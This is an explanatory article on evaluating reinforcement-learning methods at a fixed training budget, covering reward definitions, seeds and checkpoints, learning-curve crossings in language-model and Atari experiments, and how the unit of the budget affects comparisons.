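# Comparing reinforcement-learning methods at a fixed training budget: checkpoints, measured rewards, seeds and baselines

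## What a reported reinforcement-learning score is made of

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, called the agent, takes actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train programs that play Go and video games, to control simulated robots, and to improve the reasoning of language models.

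A paper that proposes a new method usually compares it with an older one, the baseline. The researchers give both methods the same amount of training, the training budget, and compare the average reward at the end. A typical result reads "method A scores 410 after 1 million steps, the baseline 350". The meaning of these scores depends on decisions that the sentence leaves out.

### A maze with one reward

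In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, a guide to running experiments, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) use a maze to explain the basic terms. The maze is the environment. In each environment step, the agent takes an action and the environment returns a new position and a reward. The reward is 1 when the agent reaches the goal and 0 on every other step. Reaching the goal ends the episode, and the agent starts again. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, which gives an action, or a probability for each action, at every position in the maze. The agent learns by changing its policy.

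The return is the sum of the rewards over one episode. Many papers discount it, so that later rewards count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γ^(T−1)·r_T

Here T is the number of steps in the episode and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. In the maze only the last reward differs from zero, so the return is γ^(T−1). The discounted return measures how quickly the agent reaches the goal. With γ = 0.99, an agent that needs 17 steps earns about 0.85 and one that needs 200 steps earns about 0.14. Without discounting (γ = 1), the return in this maze measures only whether the agent reaches the goal, so both agents earn 1, as does one that takes 10,000 steps.

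### Runs, seeds, checkpoints and learning curves

A run is one complete training of one agent from its starting state. In the first run that Patterson and colleagues describe, the agent stumbled on the goal in under 200 steps, then spent so long on its next episode that the return was practically zero. By the end of the run, it reached the goal in 15 to 17 steps every time. A run's learning curve plots performance against the training budget used so far. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) point out in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that this curve shows how quickly the agent learns, the highest level it reaches, how stable it is, and whether more training would probably help.

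Two summaries of the curve are common. Final performance is the score at the end of the budget. The area under the curve is the average (or sum) over the whole curve, so faster learning also raises it. In the maze run the average was 0.827, not far below the final level of about 0.85, because the slow start took only a small part of the budget. With a shorter budget, the average would have been much lower.

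A second run of the same method on the same maze will produce a different curve. Patterson and colleagues give two reasons: agents can start out different because neural networks begin with random weights, and each agent then sees its own stream of experience. They compare a method to a breed of laboratory rat and an agent to one animal. A claim about a method is like a claim about the whole breed, so a single agent is weak evidence for it.

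The seed is the number that initializes a run's random number generators. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) compared agents with and without memory in a small grid world, where the seed fixed the initial weights, the order of the training maps and the random draws used to choose the agent's actions. Rerunning a seed reproduced the trained network bit for bit. Changing the seed can produce a completely different learning curve, according to *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

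A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent at one point in training. Reveron-Fonseca saved one every 10,000 steps of a 200,000-step run, for a total of 21 including the untrained agent, and tested each one once on 32 maps that the agent had not trained on. Those 21 results formed the learning curve. The final agent then played 64 further maps, and its success rate on them was the run's main score.

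### Three kinds of reward

The task reward, also called extrinsic reward, defines the task. In the maze, it is the 1 at the goal. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) note in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a yes-or-no reward like this gives the agent no guidance until it first reaches the goal. One remedy is to reward the agent for getting closer.

A shaped reward is the task reward plus terms that a designer has written to give guidance along the way:

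r_shaped = r_task + F

In the maze, F might be 0.01 for every step that brings the agent nearer to the goal. A badly chosen F can change which policy is best, though potential-based shaping terms provably do not.

An intrinsic reward is one that the agent computes from its own experience. It may be a bonus for entering places the agent has seldom visited, or a reward for surprise. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used the second kind: their agents tried to predict the consequences of their own actions, and the larger the error, the larger the reward. Most methods add the two signals:

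r = r_task + β·r_int

The weight β is a hyperparameter, which the researcher sets before training. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, tried five fixed values between 0.1 and 2 on five grid-world tasks and found that the results for a given value varied substantially across tasks and seeds. Yu and colleagues give a variant, λ·r_int + (1 − λ)·r_task, in which raising the weight of the bonus lowers the weight of the task reward. The bonus therefore counts half as much as the task reward when β is 0.5, but just as much when λ is 0.5.

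Papers use these terms differently. Nguyen and Nguyen call the sum with β a "shaped reward". *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats a language model's reward for putting its answer in the required format as intrinsic, but a designer wrote that rule, so the reward is closer to shaping. The label may mislead, so it is better to check the paper's formula.

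The reward used to train an agent can differ from the reward a paper reports. Suppose the maze agent gets a bonus of 1, weighted by β = 0.1, for each square it enters for the first time in an episode, with no discounting. An agent that wanders through 40 squares and never finds the goal collects 4.0. An agent that walks straight to the goal over 17 new squares collects 1.7 + 1 = 2.7. The wandering agent has the higher training reward, even though its task reward is 0 and the other agent's is 1. Burda and colleagues separated the two rewards completely by training agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments and using the task reward only to evaluate them.

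The reported score can also differ from the quantity the agent was trained on when nobody has added a bonus. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, describes how this happens on Atari video games, a standard set of test tasks. Training code commonly clips every reward to the range from −1 to 1, so a gain of 1,000 points counts the same as a gain of 1, and most methods maximise a discounted sum. Papers then report the undiscounted game score. This may be reasonable, since Machado and colleagues observe that agents on these games generally reach higher undiscounted scores when they train on the discounted sum. But a reader cannot infer the reported quantity from the description of the training.

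### Scores during training and scores in separate tests

An agent has to explore while it learns, which in the maze means trying corridors that do not look best. Under a common rule called ε-greedy, the agent acts at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action it currently rates highest. With ε = 0.1, about one in six 17-step paths contains no random move (0.9¹⁷ ≈ 0.17). Returns from training episodes therefore tend to understate what the same policy could earn without exploration.

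Researchers can report those training returns, which Patterson and colleagues call online returns, or they can stop the agent's learning and measure its returns in separate test episodes. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the Atari games as a test bed, trained agents for 5,000 episodes, then tested them for 500 and averaged the test results over 30 runs.

Machado and colleagues object to scoring an agent by a test at the end of training, because the agent could play badly throughout training just to gather information, then switch to its best play for the test and score well. They prefer the average score over the last training episodes, and their own benchmark reports the average of the last 100 episodes at four points during training. Patterson and colleagues regard the two measures as belonging to different problems. Online returns measure how well an agent balances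 exploring against collecting reward while learning, whereas test returns measure only how good a policy it has found by then, however badly it performed during training.

The agent's intended use seems the best guide to whether a paper should report training or test rewards. Bad actions during training matter when an agent learns while running a real machine, but not when it trains in a simulator and is then used without further learning. Training and test curves can look much alike in print, so a paper has to state which one it plots. It also has to state how the agent chooses actions in the test, because some tests keep the randomness. Reveron-Fonseca sampled test actions from the policy's probabilities, and Machado and colleagues report that on Atari, policies with a little random action tend to score higher than those without.

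### The choices behind one comparison

The sentence "method A scores 410 after 1 million steps, the baseline 350" rests on at least six choices:

- The researchers stopped training at 1 million steps, and at 200,000 or 10 million the order might be the reverse.
- A "step" may be one decision by the agent or one frame of the game, and on Atari, where agents usually hold each action for four frames, Castro equates 200 million frames with 50 million decisions.
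- The 410 may belong to the last checkpoint, to the best one, or to an average of several, as in *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026), where each run's score is its mean test return over the last 25 of 100 equal stretches of training.
- The reward behind the 410 may be the task reward alone or may include shaping terms and bonuses, with or without discounting.
- The 410 may come from one run or from the average of many, and with few runs a gap of 60 may be luck.
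- The 350 may reflect careful tuning of the baseline for this task, or default settings that someone chose for a different one.

A paper can state most of this in a few lines. In *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the main measure is the undiscounted return in test episodes that do not update the agent, taken at a common number of environment steps and averaged over 10 seeds. The shaded bands around the curves show one standard deviation across runs, and the paper notes that they are not confidence intervals for the mean.

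### Speed, level and reliability

People use a single score, even a fully specified one, to judge three separate things: how fast a method learns, how good it becomes, and how reliably it gets there. Scores of 410 and 350 at 1 million steps mostly compare learning speed if both learning curves are still climbing, but they compare the levels the methods reach if both curves have been flat for a long time. Patterson and colleagues advise training past the planned budget at least once to find out whether scores at that budget compare speed or the level reached.

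A mean score does not show how reliably a method learns. Suppose that method A scores 500 in four runs and 50 in a fifth, while all five runs of the baseline score 350. The means are 410 and 350, as in the example. Method A beats the baseline in four runs but barely learns the task in the fifth. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the user can train several agents and discard the failures.

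Patterson and colleagues acknowledge that learning speed and stability have no agreed definitions. They suggest setting a threshold for reasonable performance, then measuring speed as the number of steps until the agent crosses it and stability as how often the agent later falls below it. Because an untrained agent can cross the threshold in one lucky episode, they would require several consecutive results above it, such as three, though they concede that no theory supports that number.

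Reveron-Fonseca used a similar rule, under which a run had "acquired" the task once two consecutive checkpoints succeeded on at least 75% of the maps, or on a higher share if the untrained agent had already done well. For each run, the study separately recorded whether the run acquired the task, the step at which it did so, the area under the curve and the final success rate. Methods can rank differently on these measures. A method that learns quickly but levels off early may reach the threshold first and have the larger area under its curve, yet finish with the lower success rate.

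## How the length of training changes which method looks better

Suppose that method X improves quickly and levels off early, while method Y starts slowly but keeps improving for longer and eventually overtakes X. X scores higher only at budgets before their learning curves cross. A reader who sees scores from a single budget can tell which method is ahead at that budget, but not whether the curves ever cross or whether they would cross with slightly more training.

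### A learning curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe learning curves with a formula that makes crossings easy to study:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the computation spent on training and R(C) is the expected reward after that much training. The other symbols have these meanings:

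- R₀ is the reward before training.
- A is the ceiling, which the reward approaches as training continues.
- C_mid is the computation at which the method has made half of its total gain, A − R₀.
- B sets the steepness of the curve.

At four times C_mid, a method with B = 1 has made 80% of its eventual gain, and a method with B = 2 has made 94%. Khatri and colleagues therefore interpret a larger B as greater efficiency. Below C_mid, however, a method with a larger B has made less of its gain. At a quarter of C_mid, the share is 20% with B = 1 and 6% with B = 2.

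In an invented example, methods X and Y both start at R₀ = 0.20 with B = 1. X has a ceiling of 0.50 and C_mid = 1, while Y has a ceiling of 0.62 and C_mid = 4.

| Computation C | Method X | Method Y | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.350 | 0.284 | X |
| 4 | 0.440 | 0.410 | X |
| 6.5 | 0.460 | 0.460 | tie |
| 16 | 0.482 | 0.536 | Y |
| 64 | 0.495 | 0.595 | Y |

The tie follows from setting the two gains equal, 0.30/(C + 1) = 0.42/(C + 4), which gives C = 6.5.

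Looking at the slopes helps only if training has gone far enough. At C = 4, Y is behind but rising more than twice as fast as X, so it may overtake X. At C = 1, X is ahead and also rising slightly faster, so a researcher who stopped there would expect X to stay ahead, even after seeing the full curves up to that point, and would probably drop Y.

### Ceilings and speed in language-model training

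Khatri and colleagues used the formula to study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a language model trains on problems whose answers a program can check. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). In most of them, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 problems and, every 100 training steps, had the model answer each one 16 times. The share of correct answers, called the pass rate, gave one point on the learning curve.

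The first experiments varied parts of a baseline recipe in runs of about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. Some changes raised the fitted ceiling, A. The largest reported effect came from computing the model's output layer with 32-bit numbers, which raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. Without this change, the software that generates answers and the software that updates the model compute slightly different probabilities for the same word, and the update depends on the ratio between those probabilities. The ceiling was also much higher with two recent loss functions (the formulas that turn rewards into updates), CISPO and GSPO, than with the widely used DAPO.

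Larger batches (more answers per update) and longer answers also raised the ceiling but slowed early progress. With answers of up to about 14,000 tokens (word fragments), the fitted ceiling was 0.610 and C_mid was 2,542 GPU-hours. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the ceiling was 0.645 and C_mid was 11,272 GPU-hours. According to these fits, the short-answer run has made 90% of its eventual gain after 8,000 GPU-hours, and the long-answer run has made 34%. A comparison at that point would favour the short-answer run, but Khatri and colleagues found that the long-answer run later overtook it, as in the X and Y example.

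Khatri and colleagues conclude that several other choices mainly change how fast the score rises, including how to average the loss over answers, how to normalise rewards, which problems to keep in later passes through the data, and whether to penalise long answers. Researchers often adopt such techniques because they raise the score at a fixed budget. If a technique only changes how fast the score rises, its advantage shrinks as training continues.

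However, a component that raises the ceiling of a weak recipe may only speed up a strong one. The researchers combined their best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reverted one component at a time to its baseline version and trained each variant for 16,000 GPU-hours. The ceilings agreed to within 0.02, even for the variants without 32-bit precision or with DAPO. The variants differed mostly in speed. When the researchers refitted all the curves with a common ceiling, B was 2.01 for ScaleRL with CISPO and 1.77 with DAPO.

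The paper's classification is also not always clear. The off-policy algorithm governs how far the model that generates answers may lag behind the model in training. The abstract lists it among the choices that mainly affect speed, but an appendix lists it among the few that shift the ceiling.

### How far the forecasts can be trusted

If the formula holds, researchers can fit it to a short run and predict the result of a longer one. Khatri and colleagues tested this by fitting the early part of a run and then continuing the training. They fitted the ScaleRL variants up to 8,000 GPU-hours and predicted their scores up to 16,000. The corresponding figures were 50,000 and 100,000 for their largest run, and 16,000 and 45,000 for a larger model, Llama-4 Scout. The later scores followed the predicted curves closely. The fits normally leave out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the reward rises almost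 linearly.

These results are encouraging, but some of the tests were easier than the numbers of GPU-hours suggest. By the fitted values, the largest run had already made 93% of its gain at 50,000 GPU-hours and would reach 98% at 100,000. Since a pass rate cannot start below zero, the predicted rise was at most about 0.03, so predicting no further improvement would also have come fairly close. The run with 32,000-token answers was a harder test because its curve flattened much later, and the fit to the first half of training also predicted the rest of that run.

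The estimated ceiling also depends on which formula is fitted. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law, the usual choice for language-model pre-training, to the largest run. Using data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, they got a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve every problem. Starting at 5,000 GPU-hours instead lowered the ceiling to 0.74. Their own formula gave 0.645 for both ranges, and the curve levelled off near 0.65.

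Three independent runs of ScaleRL produced ceilings that varied by up to 0.015, so the researchers adopted an error margin of 0.02. They give no general margin for B, because methods with different ceilings may have different errors. The 0.035 difference between the ceilings for short and long answers exceeds the margin, but not by enough to rely on it without the longer run. Smaller differences, such as 0.605 against 0.610 for two of the batch sizes, provide little evidence about which setting is better.

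A more serious limitation is that the fitted curve can only rise, whereas training can collapse. The baseline recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of its answers were cut off for being too long. A recipe modelled on DeepSeek's became unstable after 6,000. Some GSPO runs also collapsed midway through training, even though GSPO had one of the higher fitted ceilings. For such recipes, A is the level that training would approach if it stayed stable, and the early scores may not show that it will become unstable.

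The evidence is also narrow, since nearly all of it comes from mathematics problems, with one experiment that added programming. A pass rate has an upper limit, which many game scores lack. The 1,000 test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. Runs with small batches kept improving on the test problems after they had stopped improving on outside benchmarks, so where a curve flattens can depend on the test.

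### Atari scores at four milestones

Machado and colleagues compared two methods on Atari games after 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames of training. One, DQN (deep Q-network), is a neural network that learns directly from the screen image how much reward to expect from each action. The other, Sarsa(λ) with Blob-PROST features, estimates the same quantity with a much simpler linear formula, using hand-designed features that describe the relative positions of coloured blobs on the screen. The researchers trained DQN 5 times on each game and the linear method 24 times.

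The table shows the average scores on five games, with the linear method first and DQN second.

| Game | 10 million | 50 million | 100 million | 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,088 / 1,733 | 3,411 / 3,123 | 3,768 / 3,423 | 4,395 / 2,867 |
| Beam Rider | 1,149 / 694 | 1,851 / 4,552 | 2,116 / 4,977 | 2,232 / 5,701 |
| Freeway | 28.7 / 13.8 | 31.8 / 31.7 | 31.9 / 32.4 | 31.8 / 33.0 |
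| Seaquest | 748 / 312 | 1,204 / 1,431 | 1,327 / 1,573 | 1,403 / 1,486 |
| Space Invaders | 458 / 212 | 583 / 687 | 662 / 787 | 760 / 824 |

At 10 million frames the linear method leads in all five games, and at 200 million DQN leads in four. DQN overtakes the linear method before 50 million frames in three games, between 50 and 100 million in Freeway, and never in Asterix. A comparison at 50 million frames alone would therefore show the linear method ahead in Freeway, although DQN leads there by 100 million. DQN also gains on the linear method with longer training across the full set of 60 games. It is better in fewer than 20% of them at 10 million frames, and the two methods are comparable at 100 million.

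Machado and colleagues attribute DQN's slow start partly to the need to learn its own features, whereas the linear method starts with features designed by people. The result of a comparison at 10 million frames therefore depends largely on those designed features. The comparison is fair if good features are available for the task, but it is little help in predicting how well DQN will perform once it has learned its own.

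The late leads are less certain than the early ones. In Seaquest, DQN's average lead at 200 million frames is 83 points, but the standard deviation across its five runs is 741. In Beam Rider, the lead is about 3,500 points and the standard deviation is 363, so the reversal is clear in that game.

More training also did not always raise the score. DQN reached its highest score at 200 million frames in only 35 of the 60 games, while the linear method did so in 50. In Centipede, the linear method rose from 8,227 points at 10 million frames to 15,600 at 100 million, then fell to 1,189 at 200 million. DQN stayed between about 2,300 and 3,100 throughout, so it ended ahead because the linear method's score fell so far. A curve that assumes scores rise toward a ceiling could not have predicted this reversal.

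### From 200 million frames to 100,000 steps

The 2015 DQN paper set the standard length for Atari experiments at 200 million frames, or about 38 days of play at normal speed. Castro describes how later researchers trained for 100 million, 40 million or 4 million frames instead. Castro thinks most of these shorter lengths reflect computing costs and some arbitrariness, although the research question explains a few.

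The best-known short test is Atari 100k, which Kaiser and colleagues proposed in 2019 to measure how well methods learn from little data. The agent gets 100,000 decisions, or 400,000 frames, on each of 26 games. That is just under two hours of play per game and one five-hundredth of the original budget.

*On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues, 2024) recounts how SimPLe, a method from Kaiser and colleagues, beat Rainbow. Rainbow, an improved DQN, was then the strongest method on the long benchmark. Van Hasselt and colleagues replied with Data-Efficient Rainbow (DER), which beat SimPLe. DER was Rainbow with hyperparameters tuned for the short budget, whereas the Rainbow that SimPLe had beaten was tuned for a run 500 times as long. For example, Rainbow updates its network every four steps, while DER updates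 after every step and so makes four times as many updates from the same experience.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues then studied how much good hyperparameters depend on the budget. They took DER and a variant of DQN, both developed for Atari 100k, and varied one hyperparameter at a time on the 26 games, with five seeds for each setting. They scored the agents at 100,000 steps and again in runs of 40 million frames, which are a hundred times as long. The whole study included about 108,000 training runs.

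Many rankings changed with the budget, and some reversed:

- Shrinking the network's image-processing layers to a quarter of their usual width gave the worst result at 100,000 steps and the best at 40 million frames.
- Updating the network after every step was best in the short runs, while less frequent updates did substantially better in the long ones.
- Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, was worse than no normalisation in the short runs and the best option in the long ones.
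- The best value of a small constant in the Adam optimiser, which people usually set only to avoid numerical errors, was about 100 times as large in the long runs.

The researchers devised a consistency score to summarise such changes. For each value of a hyperparameter, they take the difference between its best and worst rank across the conditions and divide it by the largest possible difference. They then average the results over all values. If three values rank 1, 2, 3 at one budget and 3, 2, 1 at another, the normalised differences are 1, 0 and 1, so the score is 0.67. If the order never changes, the score is 0. Values whose results overlap within the statistical uncertainty share a rank, so that small random differences don't count as reversals.

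Castro cites the study as evidence that the ranking of algorithms depends on the length of the experiment, although the experiment ranked settings of a single algorithm. The finding still matters for comparisons between algorithms, because each one has to be run with some setting. If a researcher tunes two methods at 100,000 steps and then compares them at 40 million frames, the result may depend on which method's settings happened to suit longer training. Machado's milestones directly show a reversal between algorithms.

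Obando-Ceron and colleagues suspect the cause is that an agent's training data comes from its own changing behaviour, and its learning targets depend partly on its changing estimates. An update rule that suits the first two hours of play may therefore not suit the following weeks. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately. They also chose by hand which settings to try in the long runs, based on the short runs, so they may not have tried the best settings for long training.

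### Final performance, area under the curve and time to a threshold

Reporting the whole learning curve avoids most of these problems, but ranking methods requires a single number. Besides final performance, researchers use the area under the curve and the amount of training needed to reach a threshold. These measures can rank methods differently at the same budget, as with methods X and Y.

For a curve with B = 1, the average score from the start of training to a budget T is

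average = R₀ + (A − R₀) · [1 − (C_mid/T) · ln(1 + T/C_mid)]

With T = 10, the measures give these results:

| Measure | Method X | Method Y | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final performance | 0.473 | 0.500 | Y |
| Average over the curve | 0.428 | 0.410 | X |
| Computation to reach 0.40 | 2.0 | 3.6 | X |
| Computation to reach 0.48 | not within the budget | 8.0 | Y |

Y overtakes X on final performance at a budget of C = 6.5, but Y's average performance stays lower until the budget reaches about 14.7, because the average still includes Y's slow start. For any budget between these two, a researcher could truthfully report either method as better, depending on whether they used final or average performance.

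The scale of the horizontal axis can also change which method looks better. Between budgets of 1 and 16, Y has the higher average on a linear axis, at 0.465 against 0.457 for X. On a logarithmic axis, which gives every doubling of the budget equal weight, X has the higher average, at 0.432 against 0.410 for Y. Papers on language models often plot computation on a logarithmic axis, so researchers who report an area under the curve should state how they weighted the curve.

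Patterson and colleagues prefer the average when the reward collected during learning is itself the goal, as it is for an agent that learns while running a real machine. If people will use only the finished agent, final performance is closer to what they need.

Machado and colleagues object to the area under the curve because it can hide a late collapse. In Centipede, the linear method looks much better than DQN on this measure because it scored far higher for most of the training, but by 200 million frames its score had fallen to 1,189. Scoring the best checkpoint would also hide the collapse. Final performance shows it, but only if the training budget extends that far.

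A threshold works well when the task has a natural one, such as the success rate a robot needs before it can do useful work. Otherwise, the choice of threshold can determine which method looks better, since X is first to reach any level below 0.46 and Y is first to reach any level above it. X never reaches 0.50, so it has no step count to include in an average, and leaving out such runs would make an unreliable method look fast.

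### Choosing a length

The main argument for short budgets is that they save compute time. On the hardware that Obando-Ceron and colleagues used, a run of 100,000 steps took 2 to 4 hours and a run of 40 million frames took one to two days. Testing one method on 26 games with five seeds requires 130 runs, which would take 260 to 520 GPU-hours at the short length and 3,120 to 6,240 at the long one. A laboratory without enough compute for the long runs would have to drop games or seeds to train for longer, which also weakens a comparison.

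In other cases, training has to be short in practice too. A physical robot cannot practise faster than real time, and its parts wear out. If a user can train only to C = 1 in the example, X is the better method, and Y's higher eventual reward does not matter. Atari 100k is a reasonable test for such cases, provided the researchers tune every method for 100,000 steps.

Patterson and colleagues accept short experiments but argue that the research question should determine the length. A short run tests early learning, a longer one tests whether the agent can reach near-optimal performance in a reasonable time, and a very long one tests whether it can stay there. They advise against simply copying the length from earlier papers. Castro likewise asks researchers to state the length and explain how it relates to their question.

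This rule seems right. A tight budget is a good reason to run a short experiment, but a short experiment only measures early learning, so a paper that claims one method is better in general needs at least some longer runs. Castro gives the example of BBF, a method built for Atari 100k, which Schwarzer and colleagues also trained for longer to check that it kept improving.

Machado and colleagues suggest that researchers who already do long runs report the score at several milestones, which takes little extra work. Other researchers can then compare their own methods at a smaller budget without retraining the earlier ones.

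Such intermediate scores can be unfair to a method whose settings change during training. In Machado's experiments, DQN's share of random actions fell steadily from 100% to 1% over the first million frames, so at 400,000 frames, the budget of Atari 100k, the agent still chose about 60% of its actions at random. Its score at that point would understate what DQN could do with a faster schedule. Khatri and colleagues kept the learning rate constant after a brief warm-up, so a score partway through a run is a better estimate of the final score of a shorter run. When the schedule depends on the planned length of training, a fair comparison at a small budget needs a separate run designed for that budget.

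## What the training budget counts

Researchers set training budgets in decisions, game frames, GPU-hours and several other units. Two methods with equal budgets in one unit can have very different budgets in another. Every unit also leaves some resource uncounted, which favours methods that use a lot of it. In the table, a gradient update is one adjustment of the network's weights.

| Unit of the budget | What it leaves uncounted | Methods it favours |
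|---|---|---|
| Episodes | Steps within each episode | Those that gather a lot of experience per episode |
| Environment steps | Computation per step | Those with many updates per step, large networks or several networks |
| Game frames | Computation per frame | The same, and also those that choose a new action often |
| Gradient updates | Experience and computation per update | Those that use large batches, or generate a lot of data and keep the most useful part |
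| Generated tokens | Computation spent on updates | Those that write short answers or reuse old ones |
| GPU-hours | Experience | Those with cheap updates and a fast simulator |
| Elapsed time | Number of machines | Those that can do much of their work in parallel |

### Steps and episodes

Patterson and colleagues illustrate the problem with measuring training in episodes by imagining two agents in a maze. One is model-based, meaning it learns to predict how the environment responds to its actions and uses those predictions to plan. It explores for 9,999 steps in its first episode and takes a nearly optimal route in its second. The other agent doesn't learn a model and finds the goal after 100 steps in its first episode. The model-based agent seems to learn much faster when performance is plotted against episodes, but the difference may be small when it is plotted against steps, because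 the other agent could complete about 100 episodes of that length during the model-based agent's first one.

A fixed number of episodes gives the slower agent more training data in the maze, where good agents finish sooner. But in many Atari games, episodes last longer the better the agent plays. Machado and colleagues point out that an agent that learns early in these games gets more data than a slower one, which magnifies the difference between them.

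Both papers therefore recommend a budget of steps or frames. This also makes running times predictable, since a poor agent can take a very long time to finish a fixed number of episodes. The number of episodes is still worth reporting when each one takes a lot of work to start. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of 500 drone missions, where the count matters if someone has to launch every drone.

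### Episode cutoffs

An agent that gets stuck may never finish an episode, so many environments have a cutoff, a maximum number of steps after which the agent goes back to the start. Patterson and colleagues tested cutoffs of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps on Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The agent loses one point per step. With shorter cutoffs, the same algorithm had a higher mean return and varied much less between runs.

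Part of the cutoff's effect on returns is arithmetic. Suppose that five agents need 150, 180, 190, 1,000 and 5,000 steps to get out, at a reward of −1 per step. With a cutoff of 10,000 steps, their mean return is −1,304, and the best and worst differ by 4,850 points. Lowering the cutoff to 200 changes the mean to −184 and the difference to 50. The cutoff also makes the task easier, because it ends the episode for an agent that would otherwise have to find its own way out.

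Early Mountain Car experiments did not limit episode length, and agents took a few thousand steps on average to finish their first episode. A later, widely used version ended episodes after 200 steps, so two papers reporting results on "Mountain Car" may have used tasks of very different difficulty. Patterson and colleagues recommend a large cutoff that is still well below the total number of training steps, so that one bad episode cannot use up the whole run.

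*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) describes a similar problem in Atari papers. Machado and colleagues had stopped each game after 5 minutes, while most other papers allowed 30. In games such as Atlantis, where a good agent never dies, the score grows roughly in proportion to time, so it is about six times as high with the longer limit. The limit can also hide differences between methods. Three strong agents had almost the same score on Atlantis because all three survived until time ran out.

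Toromanoff and colleagues scored Rainbow and their extension of it, Rainbow-IQN, under several time limits per game, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the human world record. Rainbow's median score was 2.35% with 5 minutes, 2.61% with 30 minutes and 2.83% with no limit. Rainbow-IQN scored higher with both 5 minutes (2.61%) and 30 minutes (2.81%), but its 5-minute score only matched Rainbow's 30-minute score. These gaps are small, and most games had a single training run, so they are weak evidence about which agent is better. They do show that changing the time limit can affect a score as much as changing the algorithm. The researchers recommend removing the limit and ending a game only after 5 minutes without any reward.

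### Decisions and frames

Frame skipping means repeating each action for several frames, usually four on Atari. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), the first DQN paper, explains that running the game takes much less computation than choosing an action, so an agent that acts on every k-th frame can play about k times as many games in the same time. *Go-Explore* (2019) warns that papers often don't make clear whether they count all frames or only those on which the agent acts.

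The number of frames can exceed the number of decisions by more than the usual factor of four. In *Optimistic Policy Regularization*, Pham, Vaze and Chin (2026) trained agents on 49 Atari games for 10 million decisions and compared them with published results from 50 million. Their method had a median score of 148.4% of the human level, against 82.0% for PPO, the standard algorithm it modifies. It used a fifth as many decisions but only 20% less game time, because the environment skipped frames and the training code skipped them again. The agent therefore held each action for 16 frames, or about a quarter of a second, and 10 million decisions took 160 million frames, compared with 200 million for the published results.

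Pham and colleagues state this and that the comparison does not match sample efficiency. The agents also had different neural networks. On ten games, switching from the older network to the newer one without adding the new method raised the median from 56.4% to 152.6%.

Machado and colleagues would count the skipped frames, because how often an agent acts is part of the method. Agents that hold each action for longer see more of the game per decision, so a budget of decisions favours them. Budgeting by frames instead favours agents that act more often, because they get more decisions to learn from, although they also need more computation.

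### Equal steps with unequal computation

A step budget does not limit how much an agent computes between steps. This was the main issue in the dispute over SimPLe and Rainbow. SimPLe learns to predict the game's next screens and lets the agent practise inside the predicted game, and this practice did not count toward the budget. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019), which introduced the method, SimPLe outperformed Rainbow and PPO even when those methods had twice as many real steps.

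*When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, 2019) puts that practice at 15.2 million samples. DER, their retuned version of Rainbow, instead replayed 3.2 million samples from its memory of real play. DER matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 real steps and beat it in 17 of 26 games at 100,000.

*Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (Kielak, 2020) tested whether extra updates alone could explain SimPLe's lead. If SimPLe's learner were a network like Rainbow's, its simulated practice would amount to about 31 updates per step. Kielak raised Rainbow from its usual 0.25 updates per step to 8, and the two methods won 13 games each. Rainbow finished within 24 hours on eight processor cores, while SimPLe took more than three weeks. Kielak concludes that the improvement came from the additional updates,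 not the learned model. This is plausible, but both retests also changed other settings, such as how early in training the updates begin, so they do not isolate the effect of the number of updates.

For methods of this kind, Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, approximate the computation as

C ∝ σ · N · D

where σ is the number of updates per step, N is the size of the network and D is the number of environment steps. At the same D, an agent that makes eight times as many updates with a network five times as large uses about 40 times the computation.

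Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, measured the computation and plotted it beside the scores. They enlarged BBF, the method built for Atari 100k, in two ways: Scaled BBF uses a single, much wider network, while MeanQ-BBF averages the estimates of an ensemble of five networks. They tested all three methods on Atari 100k with five seeds per game. The score is the interquartile mean (IQM), the mean of the middle half of the results, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is average human play.

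| Method | Parameters | IQM score | GPU-hours relative to BBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBF | 39 million | 0.84 | 1 |
| Scaled BBF | 210 million | 0.72 | 14.03 |
| MeanQ-BBF | 195 million | 0.96 | 8.11 |

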